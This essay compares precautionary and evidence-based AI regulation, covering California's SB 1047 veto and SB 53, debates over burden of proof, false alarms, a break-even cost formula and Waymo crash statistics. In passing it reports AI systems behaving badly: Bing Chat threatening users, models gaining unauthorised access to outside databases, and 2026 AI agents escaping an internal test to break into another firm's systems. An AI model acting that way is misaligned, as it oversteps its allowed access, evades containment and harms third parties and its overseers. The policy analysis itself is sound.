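# Evidence-based standards as an alternative to precautionary AI governance: what they require and where they fail

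## What precautionary and evidence-based AI rules each demand

Evidence-based AI governance is the view that rules for artificial intelligence, especially costly ones, should address risks that observation or testing has shown. Under its main rival, the precautionary principle, a serious possible harm can justify action before there is scientific certainty about it. The two views conflicted in September 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have regulated the most expensive AI models. One of his objections was that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

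The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take precautions before training a model that would use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one with 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. They would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, they would have had to run the tests and assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; or harm of similar gravity by other routes. They could not have released the model if the risk of such a harm was "unreasonable". Outside auditors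 would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued.

### From a harm to a rule

The cyberattack clause helps illustrate the difference between harm and risk. Suppose a criminal asks an AI model how to break into the computers that run a regional power grid, follows its instructions, and causes a blackout that costs $600 million. The blackout is the *harm*, which is damage that has already happened and that someone can at least try to add up. *Risk* combines the chance of such a blackout with how bad it would be, and it can exist before anyone loses power.

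Nobody can observe a risk directly, so people test the model instead. An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, engineers might build a replica of a power grid's control network and test whether the model can break in. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, such as fifty replica networks with a point for each break-in, which lets engineers compare models. A *standard* is a published, agreed way of doing or measuring something. It might specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, and how testers report failures. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

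A *rule* imposes a legal duty. Process rules govern how developers work ("run the fifty break-in tests and publish the score"), while substantive rules limit what they may build or release ("no release with a score above forty without safeguards"). SB 1047 consisted mostly of process rules, but it included one major substantive rule, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

A perfect score on fifty test break-ins doesn't show that an AI system could cause a blackout, because real grids have staff who may notice an attack. The system may also add little risk if the criminal already had a good hacking manual. SB 1047 accounted for this by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. That exclusion is a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A rule based on excellent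 measurements can still fail if the score doesn't establish the risk or the risk doesn't justify the rule.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution came to AI from environmental and product-safety policy, in weaker and stronger forms. The weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where damage threatens to be serious or irreversible, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle is more modest than its reputation, because it rules out only one reason for inaction. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the damage would be slight, and the principle does not say who bears the burden of proof.

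The strong form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. The participants dropped the conditions that the damage be serious and the measure cost-effective, and wrote that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...". They thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and then left the victims to prove what had hurt them.

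These positions differ from each other and from the evidence-based one on who must prove something, how strong the proof must be, and what people may do in the meantime. The first of these is the burden of proof, which covers both who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is none.

| | Who must prove | How strong the proof must be | What is allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Left open | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, short of certainty | Government may take cost-effective measures |
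| Strong precaution | The developer | Enough to vouch for harmlessness | Government may restrict the activity |
| Evidence-based approach | Usually whoever wants the rule | Observation or testing, and more of it for costlier rules | Release, perhaps with duties to test and report |
| SB 1047 as passed | The developer tests; the Attorney General makes the case in court | "Reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk" | Release on the developer's own assessment |

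On this reading, the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom was closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement, because it required care but allowed some risk. An earlier version leaned toward Wingspread and centered on a "positive safety determination". *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, described this as a developer's reasonable belief that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one.

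### Drugs and the EU AI Act

Drug approval combines precaution with a demand for evidence, so the two are not simply opposites. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires a maker to test a new drug extensively, first in the laboratory and then on human subjects under supervision, before it approves the drug for sale. The maker must show that the drug is acceptably safe, and surveillance continues after approval because nobody can anticipate every consequence. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, presents this process as a clear case of precaution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses medicine, with its preference for randomised trials, as its example of evidence-based policy on firm scientific foundations.

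Drug approval is both precautionary and evidence-based. It is precautionary because it determines who carries the burden of proof and keeps the drug off the market until that burden is met, and evidence-based because the burden is met through a trial. A law can therefore be demanding in both respects, and the interesting disagreements are about particular combinations of the two.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to testing, because AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation in 2025, in the judgment of Bommasani, Singer and their co-authors. Where a good test exists, the burden of proof mostly determines who pays to run it. Without one, the burden determines whether the product can be sold. If the maker must prove the product safe, it stays off the market because no test can show that. If the regulator must prove it harmful, the same lack of a test keeps it on sale.

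According to AEI, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies applications by the level of risk that lawmakers anticipate. A "high-risk" application, like a drug, must go through rigorous testing and approval before it reaches the market, so the burden of proof falls on the maker. Afterwards, its operators must monitor it, report on it, and have a process for shutting it down if it does significant unexpected harm. Applications in the lower classes have lighter disclosure duties and can reach the market without this approval. How strong the proof must be depends a good deal on technical standards.

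AEI traces the AI Act's design to the precautionary principle, which has been in the EU's treaties since Maastricht in 1992. An advocate of evidence-based rules would probably object less to the Act's testing requirements than to its sorting of systems by risk, which lawmakers based on harms they anticipated. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues made a similar complaint about another part of the Act in a September 2024 statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The Act and a US executive order of the time both singled out some models by the amount of computation used in training, and the statement found "no solid evidence behind these numbers". The same objection could have been made to SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

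### How California came to ask for evidence

The argument predates SB 1047. In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, proposed an "innovation principle" as an alternative to the precautionary principle. They argued that most new technologies benefit society and pose modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and build guardrails where necessary. They criticized the strong precautionary principle, under which the government limits a technology until its proposer or someone else proves it safe, and left out Rio's weaker version. The innovation principle mainly sets a default of allowing new technologies, and it doesn't specify what evidence would show that a guardrail had become necessary.

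The fight over SB 1047 was about that gap. On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. She argued that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also objected that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", and that developers had no standardised way to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. This second objection would hold even if the danger were real. Roll Call (2024) reported that eight California Democrats in the House followed on 15 August with a letter criticising the bill's attention to "hypothetical existential risks".

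Four professors wrote in support of the bill on the same day as Lofgren's letter. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but held that they were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. This is roughly Principle 15 applied to software. They also stressed that the bill asked for little, since it required no licence or agency permission before release and relied on companies' own assessments. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered both of Lofgren's complaints. He wrote that biologists who had tested recent models were already alarmed, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had released detailed draft guidance.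 He argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published their statement on 24 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Its central claim was that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", so stricter rules would need stronger evidence. Lighter measures could come sooner, and the signatories wanted several, including transparency requirements and monitoring for harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would map possible findings, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described this as closely related to if-then rules, which set in advance the duties that each finding would trigger.

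Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". These statements are consistent only if evidence can include something short of a catastrophe, and he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a forecast based on data. His other main objection was to the bill's scope. It selected models by cost and computation, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, so a small specialised model might be just as dangerous but not be covered.

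He then commissioned a group of experts to work out what an evidence-based law would look like. Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the September statement, was one of its three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer. The report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, published in June 2025, counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm. They argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also thought the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's decision was a case of weak precaution, prompted by a test result. But the report still called the evidence on hacking, biological attacks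 and loss of control inconclusive. It recommended policy that generates more evidence by having companies disclose what they know and outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 requires developers with a model above the same 10^26 threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessment results when they release a model. They must also report certain incidents to the state. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, along with the compulsory shutdown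 capability and the annual audit. Developers must produce evidence, but the law itself does not stop a release if that evidence is unfavourable; only the company's own framework might. In one of its findings, the legislature still calls for "reasonable precaution".

The criminal's $600 million blackout, for which a model supplied precise instructions, would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. SB 53 is narrower and would exclude it on two grounds. Property damage must exceed $1 billion. SB 53 also counts a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and expert-level assistance to a human only when it concerns a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

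New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws that are also built around transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of the evidence that Lofgren found missing in 2024 has also arrived. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that risks once hypothetical are now "serious, documented concerns", because models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped a company's internal test and broke into another firm's systems. State officials concluded that the episode fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Mission Local reported that September. Wiener told Mission Local that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong. But the episode was not a mass-casualty event, and Lofgren and her House colleague Ro Khanna said they did not regret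 opposing the bill. Khanna thought AI should be regulated at the federal level.

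## How much proof a rule should need

Nearly everyone in the fight over SB 1047 wanted evidence to inform AI law. They disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before acting and what should happen in the meantime. Those who ask for more proof worry that lawmakers will hobble a useful technology to prevent an imaginary harm, while those who would settle for less worry that companies will use the demand for proof to delay rules for decades. Governments have made both mistakes with other technologies. The right amount of proof depends heavily on how burdensome the rule is.

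### The case for demanding evidence

Legislators and regulators have limited time, so a rule against an imagined harm can crowd out a rule against a real one. That was part of Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047. Rules also cost money and delay products whether or not the danger exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several defenders of the evidence-based position before criticising it. One is Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were blunter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that matches people at almost every mental task. They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe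 from AGI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

Mistaken rules can also be hard to undo. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices about technology and governance can set a lasting course, as they did with the internet. But waiting carries a similar risk, because the design choices companies make while a legislature gathers evidence may be just as hard to reverse. The report therefore recommended assessing risks early.

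People who apply a demand for evidence to the same harm can also disagree about whether it has been met. Lofgren thought the evidence of AI discrimination was ample. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it and called regulation a solution in search of a problem.

### Why strong precaution gives no guidance

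The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a deeper argument against precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), long before the AI debate. He considered the principle in its strong form, which requires a government to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objected that this principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option.

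Long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who will die without them. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal. Sunstein's best-documented case is arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering cutting the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives, or about $40 million per life at the lowest estimate of lives saved and $2 million at the highest. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would close some local water systems and push households onto private wells with even more arsenic in them.

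Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. People can overlook risks in the same way with AI. A ban on releasing a model that could help a criminal attack a power grid seems precautionary if one considers only that attack, but it would also keep the model from engineers who might use it to find the grid's weak points first.

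Defenders of strong precaution have a partial answer. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replied that the principle neither requires eliminating all risk nor ignores trade-offs. He argued that it is valuable because it makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by American states, describes a version in which the promoters of a technology must also show evidence of its benefits. Requiring developers to document both dangers and benefits gives the regulator information on both sides of Sunstein's trade-off. But the difficulty returns when the evidence on both sides is poor, because strong precaution then keeps the product off the market and the public loses any benefits it would have brought.

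Sunstein's argument is also a problem for people who want proof of harm before regulating. If every option carries risk, so does releasing a model by default until someone proves harm, and a person who opposes a rule owes some evidence too. Sunstein accepted weak precaution, which he called a truism, and thought its main unfinished task was to match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. In a September 2024 statement, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues applied much the same idea to AI.

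### Which AI harms have evidence behind them

In July 2025 all seventeen signatories of that statement, and three people who had led or written the California report, set out which harms they thought had met the test. From an international scientific report on AI safety, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, they concluded that AI was already causing harm through scams, non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations. They found only partial, though possibly growing, evidence for large effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems.

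Almost all the harms SB 1047 targeted were in the partial group. The sorting therefore supports Lofgren's objection to a strict law in 2024, but it doesn't support ignoring those harms, and the twenty researchers wanted governments to speed up the search for evidence about them. The hacking entry has gone out of date fastest, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Economic policymakers, for example, rely more on theory and forecasts than health officials do. Medicine has formal systems for grading how far to trust a finding, and AI has little comparable. The researchers wanted governments to encourage developers to test models before release, with outside testers, and to have everyone involved disclose the test conditions. A reader of a test report should know, for example, whether the developer paid the testers, how long the testers had, and whether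 they were free to publish unfavorable results.

They also wanted to require large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. Someone should track what goes wrong after a model's release, which requires first deciding who has to report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. Independent researchers would get legal protection, since many companies' terms of service forbid the methods needed to test a model's safeguards. Where a danger exists even without AI, the group preferred to strengthen ordinary defences. For example, a government worried about bioweapons could regulate the sale of biological materials as well as the model. The group left the design of if-then rules for later work.

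### Why the existing evidence is lopsided

Casper and colleagues doubt that a government can take the evidence it has at face value, because that evidence over-represents some harms and leaves out others. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

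Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model that insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms, which is much harder to detect. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares laboratory tests of AI to studies of caged mice, which often behave differently in the wild. A harm that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

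Who does the research also matters. AI researchers come from a narrow set of countries and backgrounds, so they may test for American forms of racial bias and overlook caste. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found far more emphasis on technical performance than on user rights or ethical principles. According to Hiscott, only two of the 100 papers mentioned any possible negative effect. Hiscott also cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

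Casper and colleagues made this charge against the September 2024 statement itself. Five of its seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies that new rules might affect, had undisclosed industry ties. According to a note added in October 2024, several signatories had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't specify which. When the group wrote again in July 2025, it listed many such ties by name. An undisclosed interest is a good reason to read an argument more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Most of these biases would lead researchers to understate harm, but we can't tell from the biases alone by how much.

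### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that when the evidence is thin and lopsided, a government should pass rules that improve it. Their argument depends on the difference between process and substantive rules. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Because a mistaken ban takes away a good product, scientific uncertainty can be a fair reason to postpone the ban, though not always a decisive one. The same uncertainty is a reason to require the label, which costs much less and supplies some of the missing knowledge.

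They use this distinction to defend thresholds based on computing power, which the 2024 statement had criticised for lacking solid evidence. They agree that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, and that a ban based on it would need a careful cost-benefit analysis. But if crossing the threshold only means registering the model with the government, the harm from a badly chosen threshold is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

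Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register their most advanced systems and document how each should behave and how they monitored it after release. They would also document the risks that they and independent assessors had found, their plans to reduce those risks, their security, their computing resources and any shutdown procedure. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reporting of incidents.

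Most of this is paperwork, but it matters because companies otherwise have a reason to leave risks unrecorded. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a dangerous flaw and the flaw later injures someone, the victim's lawyer can obtain the email and show it to a jury, so company lawyers advise staff not to put such worries in writing. A legal duty to record risks takes away that option. Once outsiders can read the record, the company has a strong reason to fix the flaw.

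Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against the 15 goals in February 2025. Their entries add up as follows.

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partial or only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom each had only a government AI institute fully in place. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents in the way the list proposes. The scores weight every goal equally and don't measure enforcement, and Casper and colleagues based Brazil's scores on a bill they counted as enacted. The scores also predate California's SB 53, which covers several of the goals, though only as state law.

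Developers might object that 15 new duties would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most expensive ones, such as risk assessments and staged releases. Hiscott adds that large technology companies have broken voluntary safety promises before, so a law would mainly make them do what they promised. This reply is good for the biggest developers but weaker for a smaller company that promised nothing. It also leaves open how much testing is enough. EU law requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier work on evidence-based AI policy does not address how much evaluation effort a regulator can justify under that test.

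Another objection is that process rules are a slippery slope, because a company that reports its risks may give lawmakers grounds for a ban. Hiscott answers that a ban would need a separate law, which is true, but that law is what companies fear. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that regulation can creep, but that if it does so here, it will be because the new information persuaded elected lawmakers. Someone who wants evidence-based policy can hardly object to that. A company could still fear that lawmakers will misread its reports, but keeping the reports secret would not improve lawmakers' understanding.

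By this point both camps want outside testing, public disclosure, monitoring after release and protection for independent researchers, and both accept that uncertainty can be a reason to hold off on strict limits. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 statement was so vague that people could use it to stall. The 2025 version is more specific and concedes, citing them among others, that people have at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction or worse. The camps now differ mainly in how forceful policy should be. The 2025 group would encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would require it, and the 2025 group remains warier of thresholds based on computing power.

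### Tobacco, swine flu and the historical record

Critics of evidence-based policy often cite historical cases. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubt about the harm from smoking, and fossil-fuel companies misled the public about climate change although their own reports had predicted severe damage. Casper and colleagues see the same tactics in these cases and in the fights over acid rain and the ozone layer. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain for drastic action. The third is from a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and her House colleagues.

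The resemblance is striking, but anyone who thinks the evidence is weak will sound like this, including people who are right. The tobacco and oil companies were dishonest because they knew more than they admitted. Whether AI companies are doing the same is a factual question. Hiscott concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since some AI company leaders talk openly about the dangers of what they are building, though she suspects that a few do so to persuade governments that only the companies can manage the problem.

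*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how seriously industry takes evidence. It counts the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 possible federal AI rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Civil society groups had 2.3 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only private individuals cited less than businesses did. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts deeply with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they suspect those calls are a delaying tactic.

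Their numbers don't quite establish that. A citation count shows only what a company chose to cite, and the company may know a great deal from its own unpublished data. Tran and colleagues also did not check whether the companies that cited little were the ones that had demanded evidence. The results are evidence against a rival suspicion, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature nobody else can match.

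Governments have missed real warnings, but they have also acted on dangers that turned out not to exist. The case studies in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) were all warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake and received no suitable ones. For the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They gathered 88 examples that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and counted an example as a genuine false alarm if a regulator had restricted or tried to reduce a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence", that the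 risk was not there.

Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the 88 cases to be false alarms that had led to unnecessary precautions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The fourth case was the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to allow irradiated food. Of the other 84 cases, they judged 28 to be real risks, such as acid rain. In 32, including the case of mobile phones, the science was unsettled. In 11, such as the scare linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, no regulator had acted. In seven, critics had considered only part of the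 danger, and the remaining six were trade-offs between one risk and another.

The figures of 88 and four are therefore correct, but they do not show that precaution fails about 5% of the time. The 88 cases are the ones that critics complained about, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules drew no complaint. Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm is also strict. It excludes the trade-offs, which worried Sunstein most, and rules that were far too severe for a small but real risk. The 32 unsettled cases are not counted as false alarms either, although some may turn out to be. Still, these were the critics' own examples, and among those with a clear verdict, real risks outnumber false alarms by seven to one, which counts against the claim that precaution mostly targets risks that do not exist.

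Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their evidence can't support this, because nobody drew a representative sample of either. They also suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, where the mistake was obvious within one winter, but food irradiation took much longer. The agency withdrew its approval for bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving other foods again until the 1980s.

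### The break-even probability

Cost has been in the background of all these arguments, and a little algebra shows how it determines the proof required. Suppose that a harm has probability *p* in a given year and would cause a loss *L*. Without a rule, the expected loss is *pL*. A rule that averts a share *m* of the loss reduces this to *p*(1 − *m*)*L*, but it costs *c* whether or not the harm was ever going to happen. The rule pays for itself when

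*c* + *p*(1 − *m*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *m*)*L* from both sides leaves *c* < *pmL*, so the rule pays when

*p* > *c* / (*mL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. To account for Sunstein's objection, *c* has to include the benefits people lose because of the rule and any new risks it creates, as well as the cost of compliance.

In an example with invented figures, a reporting rule costs AI developers $5 million a year and averts 5% of the loss from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because grid operators hear about dangerous capabilities sooner and repair some weak points. A ban on releasing the most capable models costs $2 billion a year, mostly in lost benefits, and averts half of the loss.

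| | Loss of $600 million | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule pays above | 17% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Release ban pays above | Never | 40% | 0.4% |

For the $600 million blackout, the ban would not be worth its cost even if the attack were certain, since it would cost $2 billion and save $300 million. For the $10 billion attack, supporters of the reporting rule need to show only that the chance is above 1% a year, and a few worrying test results and some informed judgment might be enough. Supporters of the ban have to show that the chance is above 40%, which would take something close to proof that an attack is coming.

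They would also need better evidence about the ban itself. If criminals could use a foreign model or an ordinary hacking manual instead, the ban might avert only a tenth of the loss. It would then save at most $1 billion and cost $2 billion, so it would not be justified even if the harm were certain. If the reporting rule proved similarly ineffective, it would waste $5 million. Costlier rules therefore need more proof, both of how likely the harm is and of what the rule would achieve.

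The same calculation can be done with real figures for the swine flu programme. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of such a loss, the programme was worthwhile at any probability above about 4% to 7%. Side effects and lawsuits later raised its cost to around $225 million, which lifts the range to about 6% to 12%, without counting the deaths linked to the vaccine. Officials in 1976 believed that no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so their own estimates must have been well above this. The programme was therefore a reasonable bet, even though the alarm proved false. Still, a cheaper option may have been available. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there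 were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

The formula treats a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss as equally bad, but most people don't. Sunstein compares a sure loss of $20 with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses slightly less on average ($19.80), but most people would rather pay the $20. A government that shares its citizens' dislike of disasters would therefore act somewhat below the break-even point. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the losses. Developers and their customers bear most of the cost of a release ban, while the people in the blackout may never have used the model.

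The choice is harder when the possible loss reaches $1 trillion, as in the last column of the table. Even the ban then pays for itself at a probability of 0.4% a year, and no one can currently show whether the true figure is 4%, 0.4% or 0.004%. Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to name a number, while Bengio, Hinton and their co-signatories thought the risk was plainly large enough to act on. The two sides can still agree on the reporting rule without agreeing on the probability, because it pays for itself at two of those three figures and loses at most $5 million at the third. Imposing the ban by mistake would cost $2 billion a year, and rejecting it by mistake could cost far more.

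## Measuring the harm AI does

The break-even formula needs a probability and a loss. For a harm that has already happened many times, a government can try to estimate both from past cases, but only if someone kept the right records. A usable measurement has five parts: a defined event; a count of how often it happened; a measure of exposure, meaning how many chances it had to happen; a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system; and some reason to think the system caused the difference. Most published figures on AI harm give only a count. Driverless cars are the best exception, because for decades American police have recorded crashes and governments have estimated miles driven.

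### From crash counts to crash rates

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026), drawing on a public dashboard of government data, reported that the company's cars had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. These counts alone don't show whether the cars became more dangerous, because they leave out how much the cars drove. The fleet had grown, and the company's crashes per million miles fell from 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

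The events being counted also need a definition. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight, while most records of human crashes include only those with enough damage for a police report. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 up to 5 October, the robotaxi was standing still in 82, and slightly more than 80% caused no apparent injury. Comparing all 186 with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

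Waymo therefore compares narrower events, mainly crashes with a reported injury. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 injury crashes in total, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The reduction is 95% for crashes with a serious injury or a death, but this is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

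Waymo's analysts estimated the human rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars run, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where the cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate because the federal road safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Location affects the reduction more than this correction does. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mostly because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are closer, at 0.67 and 0.56.

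Both rates also have to count the same thing. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash but two crashed cars in 200 miles. A driverless car that goes 100 miles and hits someone else's car has one crashed car in 100 miles, which is the same rate. But it would look twice as dangerous if that rate were compared with the humans' one crash in 200 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the mistake would be a large one. Waymo avoids it by counting vehicles in both rates.

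The causal link is the weakest of the five parts here. Nobody randomly assigned trips to robotaxis and human drivers, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the company's earlier data came only from city roads it had mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the comparison is suited to estimating Waymo's effect on today's roads, but not to judging whether it drives better than a sober, attentive person.

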